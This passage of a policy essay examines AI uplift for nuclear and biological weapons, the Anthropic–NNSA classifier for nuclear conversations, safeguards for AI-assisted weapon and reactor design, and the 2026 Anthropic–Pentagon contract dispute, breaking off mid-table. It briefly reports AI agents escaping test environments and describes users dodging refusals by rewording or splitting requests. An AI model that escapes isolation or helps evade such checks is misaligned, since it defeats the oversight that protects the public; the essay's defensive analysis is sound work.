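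In September Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The researchers' purpose is hard to judge because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says AI amplifies the expertise that trained researchers already have. If she is right, trials with beginners could miss the people who gain the most.

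### What holds a builder back

A weapon builder needs more than knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, lists what a country would need to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, computers, money, institutions that can run a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the result. An AI model could partly replace the specialists and might help managers plan, but it can't replace the uranium or the plants.

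| Weapon | Material | Equipment | Skill and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Usually the main barrier: few countries can produce it | Large industrial plants | Many kinds of specialist working together |
| Chemical | Easier to find, though governments control many ingredients | Harder to obtain and run as the quantity grows | Trained chemists, especially for large quantities |
| Biological | Living agents multiply, but dangerous samples are hard to get | Much of it also serves ordinary research | Practical skill, and expert judgement for anything new |

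Suppose AI triples a group's chance of working out a design, from 20% to 60%. If the group has one chance in 10,000 of getting the material, its overall chance rises from one in 50,000 to about one in 17,000. If it has one chance in ten, its overall chance rises from one in 50 to about one in 17. The uplift is threefold in both cases, but it adds far more danger in the second. This is why most research on uplift focuses on biology, where the materials are easier to get.

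Help with design would matter much more to a country that already enriches uranium or separates plutonium for its reactors, because the material is no longer its main barrier. So the nuclear risk from AI comes mostly from governments, while the biological risk also comes from small groups.

AI could also help with the other barriers, for example by suggesting suppliers. Anthropic's red team rated Mythos 5 highly at planning how to acquire chemicals. But in its biological trial, the teams got the least help with acquiring and producing an agent, and every plan had a critical gap when examined.

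### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a country with plutonium and extensive physics literature might struggle to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words, equations or diagrams. An apprentice learns it by working beside someone who has it. Their definition, which Physics Today quotes, contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can store in a document or computer file and copy.

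They based the argument on interviews with weapon designers and on the history of how nuclear weapons spread. They said in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected getting the uranium and plutonium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

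From this they drew the hopeful conclusion that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented" if every country stopped designing them and the last designers retired without training successors. Someone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them, not just copy old plans.

In the Nth Country Experiment, a 1960s project described by Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to design a credible bomb using only unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, so good physicists could work out much of the design without an apprenticeship. But they never had to build the bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found that much of the unwritten skill lies in building.

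How much of that skill could an AI model supply? Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean several very different things. Some is expert judgement that somebody could write down but rarely does. Some is physical skill, such as handling small amounts of liquid accurately, and some belongs to a team whose members know different parts of the job.

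They estimate that a beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose a new kind of failure. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. They draw on their own years in laboratories. Their argument fits the cell-growing results, where more than half of Hong's beginners succeeded even without AI, but it fits the main result less well, since over 90% of both groups failed.

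AI is best at supplying advice that somebody has written down in an obscure paper or could explain if asked. It can also suggest why an attempt failed from a photograph of it. But a beginner still has to practise the physical skills, and a nuclear programme needs many people who have those skills and have learned to work together, often on materials that amateurs never handle. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore still seems stronger for nuclear weapons than for biological ones.

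### A fusor in a bedroom

An amateur project from August 2024 shows how AI can help someone acquire a difficult skill. Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student, built a fusor in a San Francisco house with Claude as his main guide. A fusor uses a high voltage to push charged atoms together so that a few may fuse. It is not a weapon, and it consumes more energy than it releases. Hobbyists and students were building fusors long before AI models could help.

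Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor* presents the young man as a total novice. But he also asked for advice from dozens of people who had tried to build a fusor, and used a website where hobbyists share what they have learned. He said that everything he had learned while helping to build houses earlier that summer was useful too. Claude at first declined to help, then gave him detailed guidance, including on how to avoid a fatal accident. He claims the machine achieved fusion, which he later tried to prove in a 36-hour livestream.

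There is no way to know how he would have done without Claude. He might have taken longer, or he might have given up. A large community of hobbyists had already written down much of its tacit knowledge, which he could collect and give to the model. Nuclear weapons have no such community, and the people who know how to build them mostly work under secrecy laws.

### How state programmes could spread what they know

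Weapons laboratories plan to digitise their old test records and train more models on secret documents, which would put more of their knowledge into files. If this works, a new designer could ask a model about something that only a retired colleague used to know. MacKenzie and Spinardi's "uninvention" would also become less likely, because the knowledge could remain after the people who held it were gone.

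A thief can copy a file much more easily than an experienced engineer's knowledge, and the most valuable file to steal might be a model's weights. If the model was trained on secret data, a rival could query it for years without the developer's filters and without the original laboratory noticing. How much the rival learned would depend on how much of the data the model had memorised.

The danger extends to companies that work with the laboratories. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the government plans to share scientific data among laboratories, universities and companies. A spy who can't get into a weapons laboratory might therefore try a partner with weaker security. Secret weapons systems stay on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, but CSIS warns that even these are not immune to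 attack.

CSIS cites no case for this warning in which a spy got weapons secrets from a laboratory's AI model, though it mentions that OpenAI has reported intrusions aimed at details of its model designs. Anthropic admits that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities if it tried hard, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't think such states are prioritizing this.

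A state that can steal a frontier model probably has good scientists of its own, which limits how much it would gain from a general-purpose model. It would gain more from a model trained on another country's unpublished test results. The worst outcome would be for the state to pass the model on, or lose control of it, so that groups with fewer scientists could use it.

Laboratories can also spread useful methods by publishing them. Another country could copy the way MADA, Livermore's fusion design assistant, divides work among agents. An amateur would gain very little, because Livermore's paper contains neither the codes nor the data a weapon designer would need.

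Biologists face the same choice about what to publish. AI models helped scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses don't infect people, and such work could lead to new treatments. The host of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) nevertheless calls the result a powerful warning sign. Keeping every method secret would slow medical research and prevent other scientists from finding mistakes, so it makes more sense to restrict only the data and models that would help someone cause harm.

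### A filter for nuclear conversations

On 21 August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced that they had built a filter meant to stop Claude from giving advice on nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. It is designed to separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or politics.

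NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that they could share without revealing secrets. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. It didn't want to hand over its customers' conversations, so it tested the classifier on invented ones. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right.

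The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying examples, never flagged a harmless one, and labelled 96.2% of all examples correctly. Those percentages imply that only about a quarter of the examples were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in all. That result is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have nearly a one in eleven chance of labelling 80 harmless examples without a mistake.

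Even a small error rate matters when dangerous conversations are rare. Imagine a million conversations about nuclear topics, 100 of them dangerous. A classifier that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. A person or another system would then have to sort through them.

The classifier did raise false alarms on real conversations, flagging some that were only about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second AI system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These are good signs, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real use, and the classifier covered only part of Claude's traffic at the time.

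Anthropic's detection system would miss about one in 19 worrying conversations if it performed as well in practice as in the test. That matters less if a would-be builder has to ask many questions over several weeks, since a single alarm may be enough for Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other AI companies, which can choose whether to use it. None of them can apply it to a stolen model running on someone else's computers.

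## What safeguards would such work need?

Weapons laboratories have traditionally isolated their work, which helps keep a design secret but does not prevent or catch mistakes in it. Each of the other ways AI-assisted design can fail needs its own safeguard. The table lists each failure with its safeguard.

| Failure | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets leak | Air-gapped computers, and access only for people who need the information | In use |
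| A member of staff misuses the model | Guardrails set up for people with security clearances | Largely untested, as far as the public can tell |
| An agent goes beyond its instructions | A short list of tools, and permission for one stage at a time | Short lists in use; staged permission proposed |
| Nobody asks about a danger | Hazard reviews | In use in nuclear engineering; untested on very large AI searches |
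| Someone accepts a bad design carelessly | Named approvers, a two-person rule and authority to stop the work | People choose the final designs now; the two-person rule is untested for this purpose |

The Frontier Model Forum, a group that AI companies set up, acknowledges uncertainty in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) about which safeguards frontier models need in the nuclear field. It points out that physical barriers and mature security already reduce the risk from AI to nuclear materials and facilities, which is less true of biology and cybersecurity. But these protections wouldn't reveal errors in a weapon or reactor design.

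### Keeping the design secret

To steal secrets from an air-gapped computer, a spy usually has to get into the building or recruit someone who works there. Need-to-know rules then limit each employee, even one with a security clearance, to the secrets their job requires.

The less restricted computers around the secret systems are more exposed to spying. CSIS notes that scientists often prepare data and run models on them, and that AI companies may work in the same places. A spy who wanted a company's commercial secrets could come away with nuclear information too. The government might also mistake the theft for an attempt to study its nuclear arsenal, and retaliate much more severely than for ordinary commercial spying. CSIS recommends strictly checking the identity of anyone who wants laboratory data from the planned shared science cloud, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

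The NNSA is nevertheless moving some secret work to a cloud, a pool of computers that many users share. It has worked with Amazon Web Services to authorise its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. In US law, restricted data includes information about how to design and make nuclear weapons. The authorisation means the agency accepts the environment's security for such data, not that it has approved the answers of any model that runs there.

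Homeland Security Newswire reports that the three weapons laboratories trained their shared language model by exchanging weights instead of documents. This keeps their files separate but makes need-to-know harder to enforce. A filing system can check whether someone may open a particular document, but a model trained on all three collections stores what it learned in a single set of weights. If it has memorised part of a Livermore report, an engineer at Sandia might get that part in an answer without anyone having decided that she should see it.

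The laboratories could limit the model to people entitled to see all its training data, but that would leave few users. They could also keep the most sensitive documents out of training and let the model look them up only for users who pass an ordinary access check. This seems better, because an administrator can withdraw access to a document in minutes, while removing its contents from a trained model is very difficult.

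### What isolation can't do

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) both report that AI agents got out of test environments and reached outside systems in 2026. The OpenAI paper describes the company's own models.

These failures show that skilled people can believe they have isolated an agent when they haven't. An air-gapped weapons network wouldn't necessarily fail too, because a physical gap is a much stronger barrier than software controls on a connected system. Even so, a laboratory should have people try to break its isolation before relying on it, and should choose its other safeguards on the assumption that isolation might fail.

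Even perfect isolation can't prevent design errors. An agent on an air-gapped computer could design a valve that will stick after ten years of heat, and keeping the drawing from spies would not fix the flaw.

Isolation can make such a fault harder to find, because outside experts and colleagues with no need to know about the valve can't examine it. Hazard reviews work best when people from several specialities see the whole design, so a laboratory has to give some reviewers wider access than need-to-know rules normally allow. That slightly increases the risk that information will leak, but it is usually worth it for a component whose failure could kill people.

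### Guardrails for people with clearances

A weapons laboratory needs safeguards that depend on who is asking and which project they work on. A public model can refuse to discuss warhead design at all, but the same refusal would stop laboratory staff from doing their jobs. The filter that Anthropic and the NNSA built for public conversations would flag much of their ordinary work.

An engineer who studies how the plutonium in one warhead ages might start asking about the parts of a different warhead. The AI system could refuse, ask her supervisor for approval, or answer and alert the security office. If it refused too often, honest staff would learn to reword their questions until it answered, and their rewording would make real misuse hard to spot.

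Limiting what the model can look up is safer than relying on training it to refuse. A determined user may get around a refusal with clever wording or by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. These tactics won't reveal documents the user isn't entitled to read if the computer never gives them to the model. The model could still work some things out from general physics, so a laboratory would still want it to refuse some requests.

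Neither method does much to stop an engineer who plans to sell the design he is legitimately working on. The laboratory can only log his requests, have someone read the log, and control what he takes out of the building. These defences against spies are old, but AI makes them more important because one person with a good model could collect and summarise in an afternoon what used to take months.

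OpenAI's announcement about Venado gave no example of a forbidden use, so it's hard to say how much the guardrails there differ from the public ones, or how well they work.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The agents in MADA, Livermore's fusion design assistant, have short tool lists, which make them more reliable. The short lists also safeguard against overreach, because an agent with no tool for editing the requirements can't loosen them.

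Granting an agent permissions in stages limits it further. The agent might run only an emulator at first, and get access to the full physics code once a person has read the first results. Sending a drawing to the workshop would need another decision. In October 2026, three US agencies recommended similar controls for training and testing AI agents, including minimal access and leaders' consent before a run starts or resumes, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Their advice is voluntary, and they did not write it for design work.

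Nuclear regulators already give permission in stages. The Vanguard USA reports that the company Radiant has applied for a licence to receive and store fresh reactor fuel at a site in Tennessee and prepare it for use. Radiant will need separate licences if it later wants to fuel and test reactors there. A mistake at the first stage can then be found before the company does anything more dangerous.

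Too many approval stages would defeat their purpose, because an engineer who has to approve 50 small steps a day will soon approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to require permission only for the few steps that are expensive or hard to undo, such as changing a requirement or releasing a drawing for manufacture.

The limits also have to be outside the model, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction. Nvidia's new safety platform puts a software boundary around each agent, and a monitor on a separate chip is supposed to stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross that boundary, according to IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026). These are Nvidia's own claims, and even if they are true, the method works only for actions a computer can recognise as forbidden, such as opening the wrong file. It would not stop an agent that invents a material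 property while using only permitted tools.

### Asking about hazards early

A hazard review is most useful before the program starts searching for designs, because the reviewers can still change the goal. If they realise that a part must survive a fire, the engineers can add that to the requirements, and the program will discard the shapes that fail. If nobody thinks of fire until the end, the engineers may have to reject all the final designs. A second review still has to examine the final designs, because some dangers depend on shapes nobody imagined at the start.

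The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, an announcement for an online seminar, describes growing interest in considering early in a reactor's design whether someone could attack it or divert its material to weapons. It suggests bringing developers, regulators and security experts together sooner, and using AI to compare design choices before construction begins. A model could add questions to a reviewer's list, but if it missed a danger while designing a part, it would probably miss it again when reviewing that part.

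Reviewers of AI-assisted designs should ask some questions that older reviews didn't need, including which score was used to choose the design, how many candidates it outscored, whether it lies outside the conditions in the emulator's training data, and whether anyone changed a requirement during the search. The answers should come from the computer's record of what ran, not from the agent's summary.

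### Sorting AI by hazard

Nobody can review every design with the same care, so nuclear safety specialists sort facilities by the harm an accident could do. In the US Department of Energy's system, an accident at a category 1 facility could seriously affect people beyond the site. In category 2 the serious effects would stay on the site, and in category 3 they would stay close to the source. Analysts assign the category by assuming the protective systems have failed, so a company can't lower a dangerous facility's category by promising to run it well.

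*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar scale for AI models. It reads like an argument for federal legislation, but it names no author, agency or political office, so readers can't judge from its origin how likely the plan is to become law.

Under the plan, the government's standards agency, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to the models and could review safeguards during development.

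The framework's rules for defence AI are the most relevant to weapons design. High-risk military and intelligence systems would need a written risk assessment and independent testing before use. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, serious incidents and the limits of their own tests, and a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face penalties. These rules would help a weapons laboratory, which can't easily find out how a commercial model behaved in its developer's tests.

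The comparison with nuclear facilities is imperfect, because a facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which staff can measure. An AI model's abilities are much harder to measure, and they can change when somebody connects it to a new tool. The hazard also depends on the task, so a laboratory would have to grade the task as well as the model. The same model could format a safety report, where a mistake would be a nuisance, or adjust a reactor's cooling system, where one could be dangerous.

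The framework's examiners would also be at the AI companies, while the riskiest uses in this field are at government laboratories. Those laboratories would help write the scale, and they belong to a department that wants faster weapons production. If the plan went ahead, examiners from outside that department would need to check the laboratories too.

Independent reviewers can compare safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the promises in AI companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. This method can identify promises that are missing from a policy, but only someone inside the company or laboratory can find out whether it has broken the promises it made.

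### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organisation, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that take account of AI.

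She argues that keeping a human in control of launch decisions isn't enough. AI already supports work such as intelligence analysis and targeting, and it could influence what leaders believe about an attack long before they decide anything. If officials have only minutes and must rely on an AI system's assessment to keep up, it isn't clear how much control they have.

These worries are mostly about use, but her reasoning also applies to design. She lists three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that people can test a technology adequately. All three matter to a laboratory that lets an agent choose simulations and interpret the results. The assumption about testing was already doubtful for new warheads.

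A fail-safe review could reveal that a laboratory has come to depend on one model for tasks that nobody had listed together. For example, the same model might help to design a component, write the safety analysis and summarise the test results. Each use might look reasonable to the manager who approved it, but a single flaw in the model could affect all three. The review has to cover the whole programme to find this kind of dependence.

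Reviewers will be hard to find because they need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, hold security clearances, and be independent enough to criticise the programme. Isabelle Williams observes that those who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review every few years would miss several generations of models, so a laboratory should also have to request one whenever it uses a model for an important new task.

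People conducting a fail-safe review can find that a laboratory's approval process is weak, but they won't recalculate the stresses in every part, so a particular design still needs its own check.

### Approving a design and stopping one

People currently choose the final designs, at least in the cases the laboratories have described, such as the Aires Tide test vehicle. This is a useful safeguard, but someone can choose the best of ten designs from an AI agent without checking any of them.

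Careless acceptance is less likely if a named person must approve the design and write down what evidence convinced them. The approver then has a reason to read the evidence, and others can later see what they relied on.

A two-person rule adds a second approver. The US military uses such a rule for physical access to nuclear weapons, requiring at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise if the other does something wrong. The rule is good protection against one disloyal or unstable person. Its value against an honest mistake in a complicated design would depend on whether the second person actually checks the design.

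A second approver who often copies the first adds little protection, as does a second AI reviewer with the same blind spot as the first. A laboratory can reduce copying by having each approver record a verdict before seeing the other's.

Many people should also have the authority to stop the work, because the person who notices a problem may be a junior technician. Restarting should require the consent of someone senior who has seen the reason for the stop. The manager whose deadline will slip shouldn't decide whether the person who stopped the work gets promoted.

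AI companies are beginning to write such rules for themselves. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's suggested practices for training frontier models include pausing, being able to return to an earlier version, and holding pre-mortems. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and tries to explain why, which makes it easier for people to voice doubts. A design team could adopt this almost unchanged. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a power to stop among the gaps in Britain's AI regulation. Which officials may order or forbid military work is a separate legal question.

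### A flow plate for a reactor

An invented example shows how these safeguards could work together. A company developing a small civil reactor wants a cheaper flow plate, a perforated metal sheet that spreads coolant evenly over the fuel. The lead engineer plans to use an AI agent to find a new hole pattern.

Before the agent starts, she meets a safety engineer, a manufacturing engineer and a security specialist. They ask what would happen if debris blocked a hole or a piece of the plate broke off. They then add a minimum hole size and require the coolant flow to stay reasonably even with several holes blocked. The security specialist asks whether the new plate could make it easier to remove fuel unnoticed, and concludes that it couldn't. They put the plate in the company's highest hazard group because uneven cooling could damage the fuel.

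The computing staff give the agent an emulator and a copy of the requirements that it can read but not change. The agent has no network connection, and a separate computer records every run. The agent tries 2,000 patterns and finds that the best ones need slightly more pumping power than the limit allows. It asks to raise the limit by 5%. The lead engineer refuses, because the pump has no spare capacity.

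The agent then returns ten patterns with their scores on every requirement. She lets it run those ten through the full physics code, and three fail; the emulator had scored them too high. She chooses the second-best of the remaining seven because the best has thin strips of metal that would be hard to inspect for cracks.

A separate team checks her choice with a different code. They also test other conditions and find that the plate vibrates badly when the coolant flows at 60% of its normal rate. The agent had done what the request asked, which covered only full power. The safety engineer stops the work. The team adds partial flow to the requirements, the safety director agrees to a restart, and the agent finds a better pattern in two days.

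The company makes one plate and runs water through it in a test rig without nuclear fuel. The measured vibration is close to the prediction and well below the limit. Two engineers, working separately, then approve the plate and give their reasons. The company includes the plate in its licence application to the NRC.

| Stage | Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who may stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
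| Request | Hazard review | A question nobody asked | Any of the reviewers |
| Search | Isolation, limited tools, fixed requirements, outside record | A leak, or an agent that oversteps | Lead engineer or computing staff |
| Shortlist | Permission for the next stage; a person chooses | A lucky score, or a badly chosen goal | Lead engineer |
| Separate check | Different team, different code, extra conditions | Errors that the first team shares with its tools | Safety engineer |
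| Test rig | Measurement | Errors in both codes | Test manager or safety engineer |
| Company approval | Two separate signatures | Careless acceptance | Either approver |
| Licence | Outside review | A company that is too sure of itself | The NRC |
| Operation | Inspection and monitoring | Faults that take years to appear | Plant operators or the NRC |

The vibration would have gone unnoticed if the company had relied on isolation. Both approvers might also have missed it and signed if they had looked only at the results for full power. A team caught it because they were free to ask about something outside the request.

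A weapons laboratory could copy most of these steps for a casing or a bracket, but it would have no equivalent of the complete test rig for the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. It would also have no outside regulator like the NRC. The laboratory would need stronger internal checks and wider design margins to compensate.

### Do safeguards cost too much time?

Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, has a serious objection to slow procedures. FedScoop reports that he told an Amazon Web Services conference that the government could no longer set the pace in computing and couldn't keep up if procurement took five to seven years. He compared AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest. He said an agency that builds its own separate system drifts towards the bank, and the system is out of date by the time it is finished.

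He is right that delay can make the work less safe as well as slower. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes, a laboratory that spends years approving it will keep using the less reliable one in the meantime. Staff may also be tempted to bypass slow procedures.

But buying a model quickly doesn't require accepting its designs quickly. Suppose the flow plate would take 40 weeks without AI, 12 for design and 28 for manufacture, testing and review. If the agent cuts design to two weeks, the total falls to 30. Extra safeguards that take two weeks would raise the total to 32, which is still eight weeks less than without AI.

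The safeguards may even save more than the two weeks they take. If the company would otherwise discover a fault in the test rig and lose eight weeks making a new plate, the safeguards save time on average whenever the chance of catching such a fault is above 25%. If the fault would otherwise shut down a finished reactor for 40 weeks, the chance only has to be above 5%. The calculation leaves out any harm to people.

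The objection is stronger for a whole programme than for one plate. If agents finish 20 designs a month and the reviewers can handle four, the backlog grows by 16 a month, and managers will want to shorten the reviews. They could train more reviewers, but that takes years. They could send fewer designs forward, but many engineers would dislike that, since producing lots of designs is one of the attractions of AI. Or they could use the hazard groups to decide how much review each part gets, with an hour's check for a sensor bracket on an unarmed test vehicle and the full process for parts that could hurt someone. The last option seems the most practical, provided the managers who want speed don't decide which group a part belongs in.

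Reviewers can also save time by reusing good evidence. According to The Vanguard USA, the NRC's new guidance takes this approach for reactors that the Energy or War departments have already authorised, and the presidential order behind it calls for a faster route for designs that have been tested and shown to work safely. This is sensible as long as the design stays the same. If an agent has since redesigned the flow plate, the old test results may no longer apply to the reactor's cooling, and someone has to check whether they do before the company relies on them.

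## Who decides what the military may ask an AI to do?

Technical safeguards can keep an AI agent within its permissions, but somebody has to decide those permissions. An AI company can attach conditions when it sells a model, its engineers can refuse to do the work, and a government that dislikes the conditions can buy from someone else. In 2026 a dispute over one company's conditions reached two federal courts, but it was mostly about using AI in war and surveillance, and very little of it concerned design. Similarly, most of the rules on new weapons deal with the weapon or the person who fires it, and their drafters weren't thinking of an AI that designs one.

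### How the companies' rules changed

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. When Google's part in it became public the next year, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it also pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

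Google could perhaps have sold a general-purpose model to a weapons laboratory without breaking its pledge, because such a model's main purpose isn't to injure anyone, even if the laboratory uses it to shape a bomb casing. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on goals that include national security.

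By then protest had become riskier and less effective. Google fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter that year asking the company to end its military contracts, but it didn't. The Maven protesters may have won because the contract was small and engineers like them were hard to replace. Military work is now worth much more to AI companies.

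OpenAI's rules used to forbid weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company removed the ban on military uses but kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as helping a Pentagon research agency with cybersecurity. A year later it announced it would provide one of its models to the three US weapons laboratories.

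The state may therefore do things with a model that the public may not. A hobbyist who asks ChatGPT to help design a missile body breaks OpenAI's rules, but an engineer at Sandia who asks a similar question may be doing her job. Anthropic also has separate terms for government customers, although its public usage policy, as the law firm blog Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon Lawsuit* notes, prohibits the development or use of weapons. When Anthropic first announced exceptions for some government customers in June 2024, it said that its ban on designing or using weapons still applied. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

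There is a good argument for treating government customers differently from the public. The public rules exist mainly to stop criminals and terrorists, and a weapons laboratory has guards, security clearances and legal authority to do the work. But the government's terms, unlike the public rules, are mostly private, so citizens usually have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit to learn whether a company lets their government design weapons with its model.

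### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

The lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon made many of those private terms public. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and later used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars.

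That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to every supplier. In a memorandum, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. The relevant section was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

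Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was meanwhile exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Amodei refused to allow Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it wasn't yet reliable enough. His objection to mass surveillance was partly technical too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, which would remain a problem even if the model became more reliable.

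Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that it is odd the two sides fought over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, since a clause that allowed only lawful uses should have excluded both. Mass surveillance is already illegal, it says, and autonomous weapons would at present do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law.

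An "any lawful use" clause probably also determines who interprets the law. Government lawyers decide what is lawful, and their answer can change with a new statute or legal opinion. A named exclusion, by contrast, stays in the contract until both sides agree to remove it. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) finds the "any lawful use" wording especially worrying because of how the current administration understands its duties under the law of war.

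The Pentagon would also have given up little by accepting the exclusions if it wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that its spokesman said it did not want AI to develop autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier write the rule. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that they would never hold "any veto power".

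A military operation made the mistrust worse. The dispute came to a head after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an operation overseas, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to any particular operation. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic only asked a question, but an officer who depends on a tool might well take a question from its maker as the start of a refusal.

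### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it as a supplier on national security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that the two threats were inconsistent, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

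Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

A few hours later, Hegseth and Sam Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. Altman said he had received guarantees about the same two uses. Observers doubted the guarantees were worth much, because Hegseth had just refused to give them to Anthropic.

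Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unlike the Maven protesters, they weren't asking their own employers to give up a contract.

### Why two courts gave different answers

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

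| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
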